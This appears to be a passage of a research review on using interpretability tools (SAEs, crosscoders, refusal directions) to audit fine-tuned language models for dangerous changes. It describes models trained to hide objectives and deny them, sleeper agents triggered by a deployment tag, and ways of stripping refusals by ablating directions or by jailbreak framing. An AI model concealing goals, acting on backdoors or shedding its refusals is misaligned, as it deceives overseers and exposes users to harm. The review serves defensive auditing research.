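The counterargument in favour of interpretability shows that behavioural tests have gaps, but not that internal tools fill them. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving auditors both behavioural tests and internal tools.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams of researchers, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

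Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to automated agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to solving the puzzle. In one example, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

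This is the best evidence that internal tools help an auditor who can also question the model. But it comes from a single model, and Anthropic had used the same puzzle while developing the agents.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues repeat the exercise on 56 models, made by planting 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. The models learned their behaviour either from documents that described it or from example conversations, and all were then trained not to admit it. Among models trained on documents, the stronger version of this further training cut confessions from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

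The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one extra tool at a time. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that the model continues as plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
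| Many prompts in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many prompts in which the auditor supplies the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the model to speak outside its usual role, where its training to keep quiet has less effect, and none of them examines the model's internals. For each tool, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than chat.

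Internal tools helped on one kind of model, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The five internal tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training. SAEs gave little benefit overall. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

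SAEs did help with one model, which had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this flaw in only one of 16 investigations by chat. It succeeded in eight when it had a list of active features, because several of them concerned regulation and criticism of government, and it knew to ask about those topics. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 on the same model, so the SAE was not needed to find the flaw.

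*AuditBench* tests something slightly different from feature tracking as OpenAI practised it. Its SAE tool listed the strongest features in the fine-tuned model on 50 general prompts, without comparing them with the original model, so features that had always been active could push those that fine-tuning had strengthened off the list. Minder and colleagues did compare the two models, using activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that Minder's agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. It would be worth giving the *AuditBench* agent the same comparison.

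The agent's limited skill was another handicap. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE listed features for competitive programming, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person might have done better, but a developer who wants to screen thousands of models has to rely on agents, and agents could use the evidence from the prompting tools.

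The difference between the two games may come from how the researchers made the models. *AuditBench* trained some of its models on documents, a method taken from the Marks game, and those were the models on which internal tools helped. If so, the success in the Marks game is better evidence about that kind of model than about hidden objectives in general. All of these models also had a flaw to find, and *AuditBench* allowed ten guesses, so it can't show how often any of the tools would raise a false alarm.

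Internal tools also showed little advantage in other comparisons. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for fine-tunes in which someone has poisoned the data for one task. It shortlists suspect tasks by comparing the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned and original models. These shortlists included the poisoned task more often than shortlists based on either of two signals from the models' internals. Some internal signals ranked every poisoned task in the top three, but only when the auditor also had clean fine-tunes for comparison. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave agents three internal tools that had helped in earlier auditing games. The agents were no better at predicting things like the cause of a coding error than agents that saw only the transcript.

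*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that such monitors identify harmful requests no better than the models' own refusals when compared at the same false alarm rate. The paper doesn't study changes from fine-tuning, and its results only partly support relying on behavioural tests. The models refused a median of 94% of familiar harmful requests but only 5% of those with a persuasive framing. A monitor could match the models' refusals on persuasively framed requests and still miss nearly all of them.

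In the auditing games, features were useful mainly because they helped auditors work out what to ask. A developer worried about weapons advice already knows what to ask and can put thousands of such questions to both the fine-tuned model and the original, so features lose much of the advantage they had in the Marks game. Knowing what to ask is not enough when the dangerous behaviour depends on an unknown trigger, because the developer can ask the right question without the trigger and get a refusal. Internal measurements could do better in that case only if they change before the trigger appears. A useful trial would have to count only the dangerous fine-tunes that good behavioural tests had missed.

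## Whether features keep their meaning through fine-tuning

OpenAI ranked features by running one fixed dictionary on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. The ranking makes sense only if each feature means the same thing in both models. Fine-tuning could make the ranking unreliable in three ways. The direction that represents a concept may rotate, so that the old feature no longer tracks it accurately. The model may learn a concept that the dictionary has no feature for. Or the dictionary may reconstruct the new activations less accurately, so that more of the change falls in the reconstruction error, which the ranking leaves out.

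Dictionaries seem to survive ordinary fine-tuning fairly well, but their features often start to fire in new situations, which makes the old labels unreliable.

### What rotation does to a reading

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a model represents dangerous requests along d = (1, 0), and the dictionary has a feature in that direction. Fine-tuning rotates the direction to d′ = (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original. A request represented with strength 5 had the activation vector (5, 0) before fine-tuning and has (3, 4) after it. The old feature's activation falls from 5 to 3, so the developer might wrongly conclude that the model has become less sensitive to danger. If the dictionary also has a chemistry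 feature along (0, 1), its activation rises from 0 to 4, even though the model has learned no chemistry.

If fine-tuning rotates the feature directions and the later layers adjust, the model gives the same answers as before even though every feature reading changes.

### How well dictionaries transfer

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the chat versions. They measured the share of the variation in the activations that each SAE failed to reproduce. Switching from web text to conversations raised this share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added 2% to 3%, so the kind of text mattered more than the fine-tuning. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, and the real gap may be wider because the chat-trained SAEs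 had a quarter as much training text.

The active features can differ between the two models even when reconstruction is good. The researchers selected the tokens where the models' activations differed most (a cosine below 0.9), which were 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model on those tokens were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this "feature drift", meaning that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features fire in new contexts instead of creating new ones.

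They tested the idea on refusals in Gemma-2-2B. For both the base and chat models, they listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined each list into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. The share of safe answers to harmful instructions fell from 100% to about 10% when they used the chat model's list, but only to about 70% when they used the base model's. A developer who had labelled the features using the base model would have had little reason to watch most of the ones that mattered in the chat model.

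Turning a base model into a chat model is a much bigger change than most customers make. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) studied a case closer to ordinary monitoring. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already a chat model, each on a different task. Three copies were trained on 2,000 examples each, and the tool-calling copy on 50. Chopra ran test examples through the original and each copy, and passed the activations through a fixed SAE with 262,144 features. The table gives the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning at layer 22 of 26.

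| Task | Raw activations | Feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Feature strengths changed less in earlier layers. At layer 7, their similarity stayed between 0.87 and 0.95.

The two columns don't necessarily contradict each other, because a large part of an activation may be nearly the same on every token. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine between these is 0.99. An SAE like Chopra's subtracts a constant before encoding, here (10, 0, 0). With one feature for each remaining entry, the feature strengths go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. Thresholds can also exaggerate a change. If a feature counts as active only above 1, a drop from 1.01 to 0.99 switches it off. Chopra correctly argues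 that any change in a frozen SAE's output must reflect a real change in the model, but that change can be trivial.

The more important result for monitoring is that all four fine-tuning tasks produced substantial drift even though they were harmless. Training on school maths and training on refusals caused almost the same amount. Chopra also found that fine-tuning consistently disrupted features unrelated to the task. Total drift would therefore be a poor warning sign, at least in a model this small. A developer would have to look at which features changed and compare them with the changes from harmless fine-tunes.

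Poor reconstruction can be mistaken for a change in the model's concepts. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives an example, though from deleting weights rather than fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the smallest half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, the share of variation that the official SAE failed to reproduce rose from 1.1% to 7.7%, and the average number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Someone looking only at the features might think the model had lost more than half its concepts. The reconstruction error is therefore worth recording next to every feature reading.

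### Refitting the dictionary in stages

One remedy is to train a new SAE on the fine-tuned model, but then we don't know which of its features correspond to the old ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points. Replacing each feature with its best single match from another SAE reproduced only about 25% of a map of the features' influence on one another. Combining up to 32 features for each match raised this to 57%.

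In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, avoided the matching problem by continuing to train the original dictionary, so that each feature kept its number. They tested the method on Anthropic's sleeper agents, including one that repeats a hateful phrase whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag. They fitted the dictionary to four combinations of model and data:

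| | Ordinary data | Ordinary data plus 1% sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

They went from S to F by two routes, one through D and one through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. They kept the features whose directions before and after each of these two steps had a cosine below 0.7. A feature with cosines of 0.5 and 0.6 would qualify, but one with 0.5 from D to F and 0.95 from M to F would not, because its direction hardly changed when the sleeper-agent data was introduced.

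This reduced a dictionary of 256,000 features to 169. Claude judged 12% of those to be related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of these features made the model repeat the phrase even without the tag. Switching off that feature alone didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off a group of ten did. For a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, the share of features judged relevant was 17% in a smaller model and 8% in one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, again compared with 4% of a random sample.

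A control experiment weakens the evidence from those percentages. The researchers used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pre-trained model, and Claude judged 17% of the selected features relevant, more than in the real experiment. Most of them responded only to single words in the new data, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method finds the right features but also many wrong ones, so researchers have to confirm each candidate by steering. They also acknowledge that a rotation of the whole representation could make the method's results misleading.

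The method needs the fine-tuning data, so it is little use to someone who has only downloaded the model.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. If a is the original model's activation on a token and a′ the fine-tuned model's, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths from both:

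f = ReLU(Wa + W′a′ + b)

It then reconstructs each activation with a separate decoder:

â = Df + c

â′ = D′f + c′

Training minimises the joint loss

L = ‖a − â‖² + ‖a′ − â′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖)

where dᵢ and d′ᵢ are the directions of feature i in the two models. Because each feature has two directions, a rotation shows up as a low cosine between them instead of a false change in strength.

The lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature:

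Rᵢ = ‖d′ᵢ‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A value near 1 suggests fine-tuning created it, and a value near 0 suggests fine-tuning removed it. For example, lengths of 0.1 in the original model and 1.9 in the fine-tuned model give 0.95.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features appeared to be specific to each model. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, which is the best evidence here that rotation is uncommon. For a few thousand shared features, the two directions had little or negative correlation. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate. These features are a small fraction of the million, but a monitor for weapons advice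 might depend on only a few features, and some of those could be among the exceptions.

Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret. In the follow-up *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features tend to fire often and on several unrelated things.

### Features that only look new

The sparsity penalty caused a large part of the problem. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the penalty can make a concept the model had before fine-tuning look new in two ways.

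Complete shrinkage occurs when a concept is present but weaker in the original model, and the penalty removes it from that model's decoder. Suppose the concept contributes 0.4 to the original model's activation and 1.5 to the fine-tuned model's, and λ is 1. Reconstructing the 0.4 would reduce the squared error by 0.16 but increase the penalty by 0.4, so the crosscoder leaves it out. For the fine-tuned model, the loss is lowest when the crosscoder reconstructs 1.0 of the 1.5. The feature's decoder vector then has length zero in the original model, so R is 1 and fine-tuning seems to have created the feature.

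In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses different features to reconstruct the same concept in each model. The researchers found pairs of features that pointed in exactly the same direction, even though each feature in a pair seemed specific to a different model.

They check for both problems with a method called latent scaling. For each apparently new feature, they find the multiple of it that best explains each model's reconstruction error, after adding the feature's own contribution back into the fine-tuned model's error. In the example, the multiples are 0.4 for the base model and 1.5 for the fine-tuned model, a ratio of 0.27. A feature counts as new only if this ratio is below 0.2, so this one does not count. They detect decoupling with a similar ratio, calculated on the reconstructions instead of the errors.

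On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed these checks. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts. Training no longer favored shrinking a direction to zero, and most of the features classified as chat-specific passed.

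The researchers also tested whether the new features affect the output. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. On nine tokens near the start of each answer, the half of the features ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the ranking did not predict which features would close more of the gap.

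Even the corrected crosscoder's features together closed only 59% of the gap over whole answers, compared with 78% on the early tokens. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured. Whether the model refuses often depends on the opening of its answer, so a crosscoder may be better at detecting a loss of refusals than a change in the quality of the advice later in the answer.

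### Small changes in narrow fine-tunes

A crosscoder may also miss the change made by a narrow fine-tune because the change is small relative to the activations. Suppose the original activation is (10, 0) and the fine-tuned one is (10, 0.5). A crosscoder that reconstructs both as (10, 0) has a squared error of 0.25 out of a total squared size of 200.25, or about 0.1%. Learning a feature for the change would therefore barely improve the reconstruction, even if that change controls whether the model behaves dangerously.

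Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖(a′ − a) − (D′ − D)f‖²

In the example, the target is now (0, 0.5), and ignoring it leaves this entire term as error. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and calculate the new term from those features alone, so that shared features can't absorb the change. They also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts and run both models on all the answers, which gives the crosscoder more text where the effects of fine-tuning are likely to appear.

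The researchers tested the method on ten altered Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. The planted changes included false beliefs, a secret word, emergent misalignment and a preference acquired through subliminal learning. They report that, without the fine-tuning data, the method consistently found features that changed the behaviour when used for steering, and that earlier crosscoders had not done this as well. However, it only matched the simpler method of averaging the differences between the two models' activations. Unlike that simpler method, it produces separate features that a developer can inspect and switch off.

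All ten models had a planted change. For each one, the researchers examined the three features that looked most specific to the fine-tuned model. A harmless fine-tune would also have three top-ranked features, so a developer can't use these successes to decide when to raise an alarm.

### Predicting side effects

MNEME, Kassem and colleagues' earlier method, automates more of the process. It trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on general text, finds the features that became stronger or weaker after fine-tuning, has a language model describe them, and sorts the descriptions into categories such as chemistry or law. It then predicts that fine-tuning has affected those categories.

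The first test was on unlearning, training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The researchers lowered three models' scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of proxy questions for hazardous knowledge, and asked which subject scores had also fallen on MMLU, a general exam. The other tests used a Qwen coding model trained on insecure code and two fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat known to weaken refusals. The random baseline is a random choice of categories, and the informed guess is GPT-4o's choice of the categories that seem related to the training.

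| Test | MNEME | Random | Informed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, Llama 3B | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Unlearning, Llama 3 8B | 92% | 47% | 45% |
| Insecure code, harmful behaviours | 68.2% | 49.7% | 27.9% |
| Ten obedience examples | 82.2% | 48.7% | 37.1% |
| Alpaca instructions | 92.9% | 49.9% | 94.1% |

For the third unlearned model, Zephyr-7B, the figure is 98% in the text but 88% in the chart. The paper's introduction also gives 50% for emergent misalignment instead of 68.2%.

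For the unlearning test, the paper defines accuracy as the share of truly affected categories that the method named, so the unlearning scores don't measure false alarms. A method that named every category would score 100%, and naming about half of them at random scores about 50%. On Alpaca, GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME without looking inside the model. MNEME is more useful where the side effects are hard to guess, as with the ten obedience examples, which contained nothing toxic.

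MNEME compares the models on general text, and the researchers warn that rare capabilities may need extra text on the subject.

### What retraining fixes and what it costs

| Method | If a direction rotates | If the model learns a new concept | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed SAE | misreads it | has no entry for it | a few prompts |
| Stage-wise refitting | follows the feature | has to reuse an old entry | fine-tuning data and four refits |
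| BatchTopK crosscoder | learns a direction for each model | can add an entry, but may ignore small changes | about 200 million tokens |
| Delta-Crosscoder | learns a direction for each model | can add an entry, even for a small change | about 200 million tokens and 200,000 generated answers |

All three remedies should reduce the extra reconstruction error that fine-tuning causes, but none removes it. Lower error also doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs fitted to fine-tuned models had much lower error than base-model SAEs but were far worse at detecting machine-written text. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A refitted dictionary therefore needs testing on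 its intended task, such as steering.

Checking one fine-tuned model takes a modest amount of computing. Running 200 million tokens through the first half of two 7-billion-parameter models takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A GPU that sustains 300 trillion operations a second would need about 2.6 hours, plus the time to train the dictionary. Repeating this step for 10,000 fine-tuned models would take about 26,000 GPU-hours, and larger models would need proportionally more.

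Each new crosscoder also needs new feature descriptions, and MNEME's dictionaries have roughly 100,000 to 130,000 features. Feature 500 in one crosscoder has no connection to feature 500 in the next, so a developer can't keep a permanent watchlist of crosscoder features. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) suggests a partial solution, which is to train a single crosscoder on many snapshots of one model. The developer's own successive versions would then share a set of features, but that set still wouldn't cover a customer's next fine-tune.

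A developer with many fine-tunes would probably have to run the fixed dictionary on all of them, record the reconstruction error, and train a crosscoder only for the suspicious ones. Diff Mining, which needs no dictionary, could serve as a second check that takes less compute. If a fine-tune adds a concept missing from the fixed dictionary without noticeably raising the error, the developer would not train the crosscoder that might have found it.

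## Features that separate refusing a weapons request from answering it

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers asked which features have to be active or inactive for a model to give advice on CBRN weapons. The best candidates for features that affect a model's willingness to answer are a signal that the request is harmful and a signal that the model is about to refuse it. Researchers can measure these signals separately. Harmful fine-tuning clearly weakens refusal, but studies disagree about whether it also changes the harm signal.

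A topic feature, like the bioweapons feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, could fire whether the model refuses a request, helps with it or summarises an arms control treaty, so it isn't enough to distinguish refusing from answering.

### Five candidates

Five kinds of feature might show whether a model is willing to help:

- topic features, active on any text about weapons
- harm features, active when the model represents a request as dangerous
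- refusal features, active just before the model declines
- compliance features, active when the model is disposed to do whatever the user asks
- features for a harmful character, such as OpenAI's toxic persona

The table gives invented strengths for each kind in four situations.

| Situation (invented values) | Topic | Harm | Refusal | Compliance | Harmful character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a weapons request | 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
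| Represents the request as harmful but helps | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Answers a harmless science question | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Fails to recognise the danger and helps | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

No single column separates all four situations. Refusal is 1 in three of them, and topic is 8 in three. The character feature is 3 in the top two rows because those requests ask the model to play a criminal, which can activate this feature even if the model refuses.

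Suppose the model refused a request before fine-tuning and now answers it. If the harm signal is still 7, the model no longer refuses but still represents the request as harmful, so a monitor based on that signal could block the answer. If the signal has fallen to 1, the monitor would fail to block it.

A legitimate discussion of arms control could produce the same values as the bottom row. The developer can't tell which it is from the features alone, and so has to compare the two models on prompts that people have already labelled as dangerous.

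### From one refusal direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that one difference-of-means direction controlled refusal in the chat models tested. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction from their activations led to unsafe answers, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

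Later work supports the importance of this direction but not the idea that it is the only one. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so some refusals survived. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues found whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. These regions are cones, made up of all the combinations

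λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ

in which b₁ to bₖ are directions at right angles and no λ is negative. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. If a request activates two of these directions with strengths 4 and 3, and fine-tuning reduces the 3 to zero, a monitor that tracks only b₁ still reads 4.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including requests for help with crimes, demands for professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. For each kind, they built a direction from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them had a similar effect. The models refused both harmful and harmless prompts more often, though the style of refusal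 depended on the direction.

SAEs help explain this. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a larger set of features that are each specific to one style or subject. The core features seem better to track, but some of them relate to harm in one dataset and to the model's own limitations in another. If such a feature becomes more active, the model might just be telling users more often that it can't process images.

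How much removing a refusal direction reduces refusals also depends on the prompts used to build it. Removing a direction built from requests about crimes made the three models stop refusing 14% to 48% of the harmful prompts they had refused before. Removing one built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of request made them stop refusing 70% to 87%. A developer who builds a refusal measure from one narrow set of prompts could therefore miss much of what keeps the model from answering.

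A fall in one refusal feature doesn't always mean the model will refuse less, because a backup feature might take over. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. Developers may also be able to train such backups into a model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that leaves several refusal directions active. In each of three models trained this way, four to six directions could individually push compliance with harmless prompts below 80%.

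### Separating harm from refusal

A direction that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by examining harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the formatting that marks the start of the model's reply. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the end of the prompt they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. This held in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

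Zhao and colleagues turn the grouping into a harm score. If h is the activation at the end of the request, the score is

H = average over layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)]

where μ₊ is the average activation on harmful requests and μ₋ the average on harmless ones. A request with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.4 at that layer, and a positive score means it looks more like a harmful request. A refusal score works the same way at the end of the prompt.

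They then tested whether the two directions have different effects by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The expected answer was "Certainly" for harmful requests and "No" for harmless ones. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests made the models switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is good evidence that the harm direction affects how the models classify a request, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether their replies sound like refusals.

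Distinguishing the harm score from the refusal score helps diagnose a jailbreak. Nonsense suffixes and elaborate templates generally lowered the refusal score, but in some cases the harm score stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harm score negative, as in the bottom row of the invented table. A monitor based on the harm score would be weaker in that case. Zhao and colleagues' version caught 42% to 75% of successful persuasion attacks, but Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, caught only 0% to 18%.

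SAEs can make a similar separation. Joad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yeo and colleagues that found different sets of features for harm and refusal. According to Zhao and colleagues, however, the harm features in that study often responded to dangerous words in the prompt. Such a feature would fire on a history of arms control as readily as on a weapons request. A developer should therefore test any apparent harm feature on harmless text with the same vocabulary.

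The evidence is less consistent for harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's activations at the end of the prompt group these requests with refused harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that they fall among the answered requests when activations are projected onto its refusal direction. If wrongful refusals do work differently from correct ones, a monitor might be able to distinguish a fine-tune that makes a biology assistant less overcautious from one that removes refusals the assistant should keep. This disagreement needs to be resolved before anyone relies on such a monitor.

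### Refusing and answering the same question

The clearest demonstration that a topic feature is insufficient uses the same hazardous questions in two formats. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) made open-ended versions of the multiple-choice questions in WMDP by removing the answer options and rewording the questions where necessary. They gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, repeating each open-ended question eight or ten times.

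In the open-ended format, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. In the multiple-choice format, they almost never refused. Llama answered even the questions it usually refused in the open-ended format, and it was correct about as often as on questions it never refused. Llama had the knowledge to answer these questions in both formats, but the open-ended format often triggered a refusal.

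For the open-ended questions that Llama usually refused, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. It was about 0.04 when the same questions came with answer options, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The main cause of the drop was the instruction to reply with only a letter, which also cut the probability of a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05.

The evidence from Qwen is much weaker, partly because it refused so few questions. Switching off parts of Llama also restored little of its refusal. Switching off the parts that favoured answer letters raised the probability of starting a refusal from less than 0.01 to about 0.05.

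Monitoring results depend on the format of the test prompts. A developer who measures refusal features on multiple-choice questions could find them almost inactive both before and after fine-tuning, and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Results also depend on how blatant the prompts are. Openly harmful requests had a similarity of 0.34 with the refusal direction, about three times that of the technical questions Llama usually refused, so an alarm threshold set using only blatant requests might not suit technical ones.

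A separate compliance feature might explain why a model represents a request as harmful but still answers it. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) identified a direction for a compliant character by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to be compliant and when it was instructed not to be. Adding this direction reduced refusals on 313 harmful prompts from 97% to 2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69% to 32% in Qwen2.5-7B.

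The compliance direction is partly opposite to the refusal direction. Their cosine was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so adding 10 units of compliance in Qwen lowers the refusal reading by 2.8.

Zhong and Li argue that compliance prevents the model from acting on a refusal signal it has already computed. When they added a compliance direction to Llama and then removed it at the same layer, refusals returned to 97%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the removal largely undoes the addition. Removing the direction two layers later still restored refusals to 86%, while removing a random direction there had no effect. This better supports their explanation, but they added the direction themselves, and fine-tuning may work differently.

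The experiment also shows why a developer should not count every lost refusal as harmful help. After the intervention, only 42% of Llama's answers clearly complied, and 56% were classified as incoherent or partly harmful.

### What fine-tuning does to the signals

*RefusalGuard* follows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it trains on ten harmful examples. Harmful prompts activate the original refusal region less and less, and the region itself moves. For a single refusal direction b that becomes b′, the measure of movement is

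drift = 1 − |cos(b, b′)|

so a cosine of 0.6 gives a drift of 0.4. Both changes closely tracked the rise in successful attacks.

The refusal direction normally moves somewhat during fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that it moved in three models during ordinary training on reasoning problems and general conversation. Much of the movement came early in training, and the layers nearest the output changed strongly in every model. Because a harmless rotation can lower the reading on the old direction, it would be safer to find the direction again in the fine-tuned model, using the same prompts, and check how strongly dangerous requests activate it.

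Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal was much more stable. After fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, their models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harm score on those requests barely changed. Adding a refusal direction found after fine-tuning could still make the models refuse harmless requests, though this worked slightly less well with more training examples. This is compatible with *RefusalGuard*, because a direction can still produce refusals when researchers add it, even if dangerous requests no longer activate it strongly.

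*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which studies code-generating models, is less reassuring about the harm signal. Harmful fine-tuning rotated the directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54.4° (a cosine of about 0.58). The paper's protective training method reduced the rotation to 20.4° and restored much of the lost refusal, which suggests that the rotation and the loss of refusal may be connected.

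The studies used different training data and measured different things. Zhao and colleagues' score is the activation's similarity to harmful requests minus its similarity to harmless ones, so it can stay constant while the activation moves. If fine-tuning lowers the first similarity from 0.8 to 0.6 and the second from 0.4 to 0.2, the score is still 0.4. A developer shouldn't assume the harm signal remains after every fine-tune. It would be worth running both measurements on the same models.

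There is less evidence about compliance. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, the original model's later layers favoured words that begin refusals, while the fine-tuned model's later layers favoured affirmative words and code. We would expect this change if compliance had replaced refusal, but it doesn't identify a compliance feature. The good evidence for a harmful-character feature concerns broad misalignment, not weapons advice.

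A developer may not need internal features to detect a loss of refusal. The same code study used only output probabilities to measure how likely a model was to begin its answer with one of 22 refusal phrases. Across five models, harmful fine-tuning cut this probability from a range of 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Internal features are more useful for finding out why refusals fell, and in particular whether the model still represents the requests as harmful.

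### BioRefusalAudit

*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) used features to try to distinguish "deep" refusals of biological requests, where the model's internals match its words, from "shallow" ones that a change of wording might remove. DeLeeuw built the project alone over a weekend hackathon in April 2026, mostly on a consumer graphics card, and presents the results as preliminary.

The audit labels each answer as a refusal, compliance, partial compliance, hedging or evasion. It then uses an SAE to measure five groups of features, for biology, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging and deception. The divergence score is

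D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

where s contains the weights for the five labels and f the strengths of the five feature groups. The matrix T translates a label into the feature strengths that should accompany it. A score of 0 means the features match the label, and higher scores mean they match less well.

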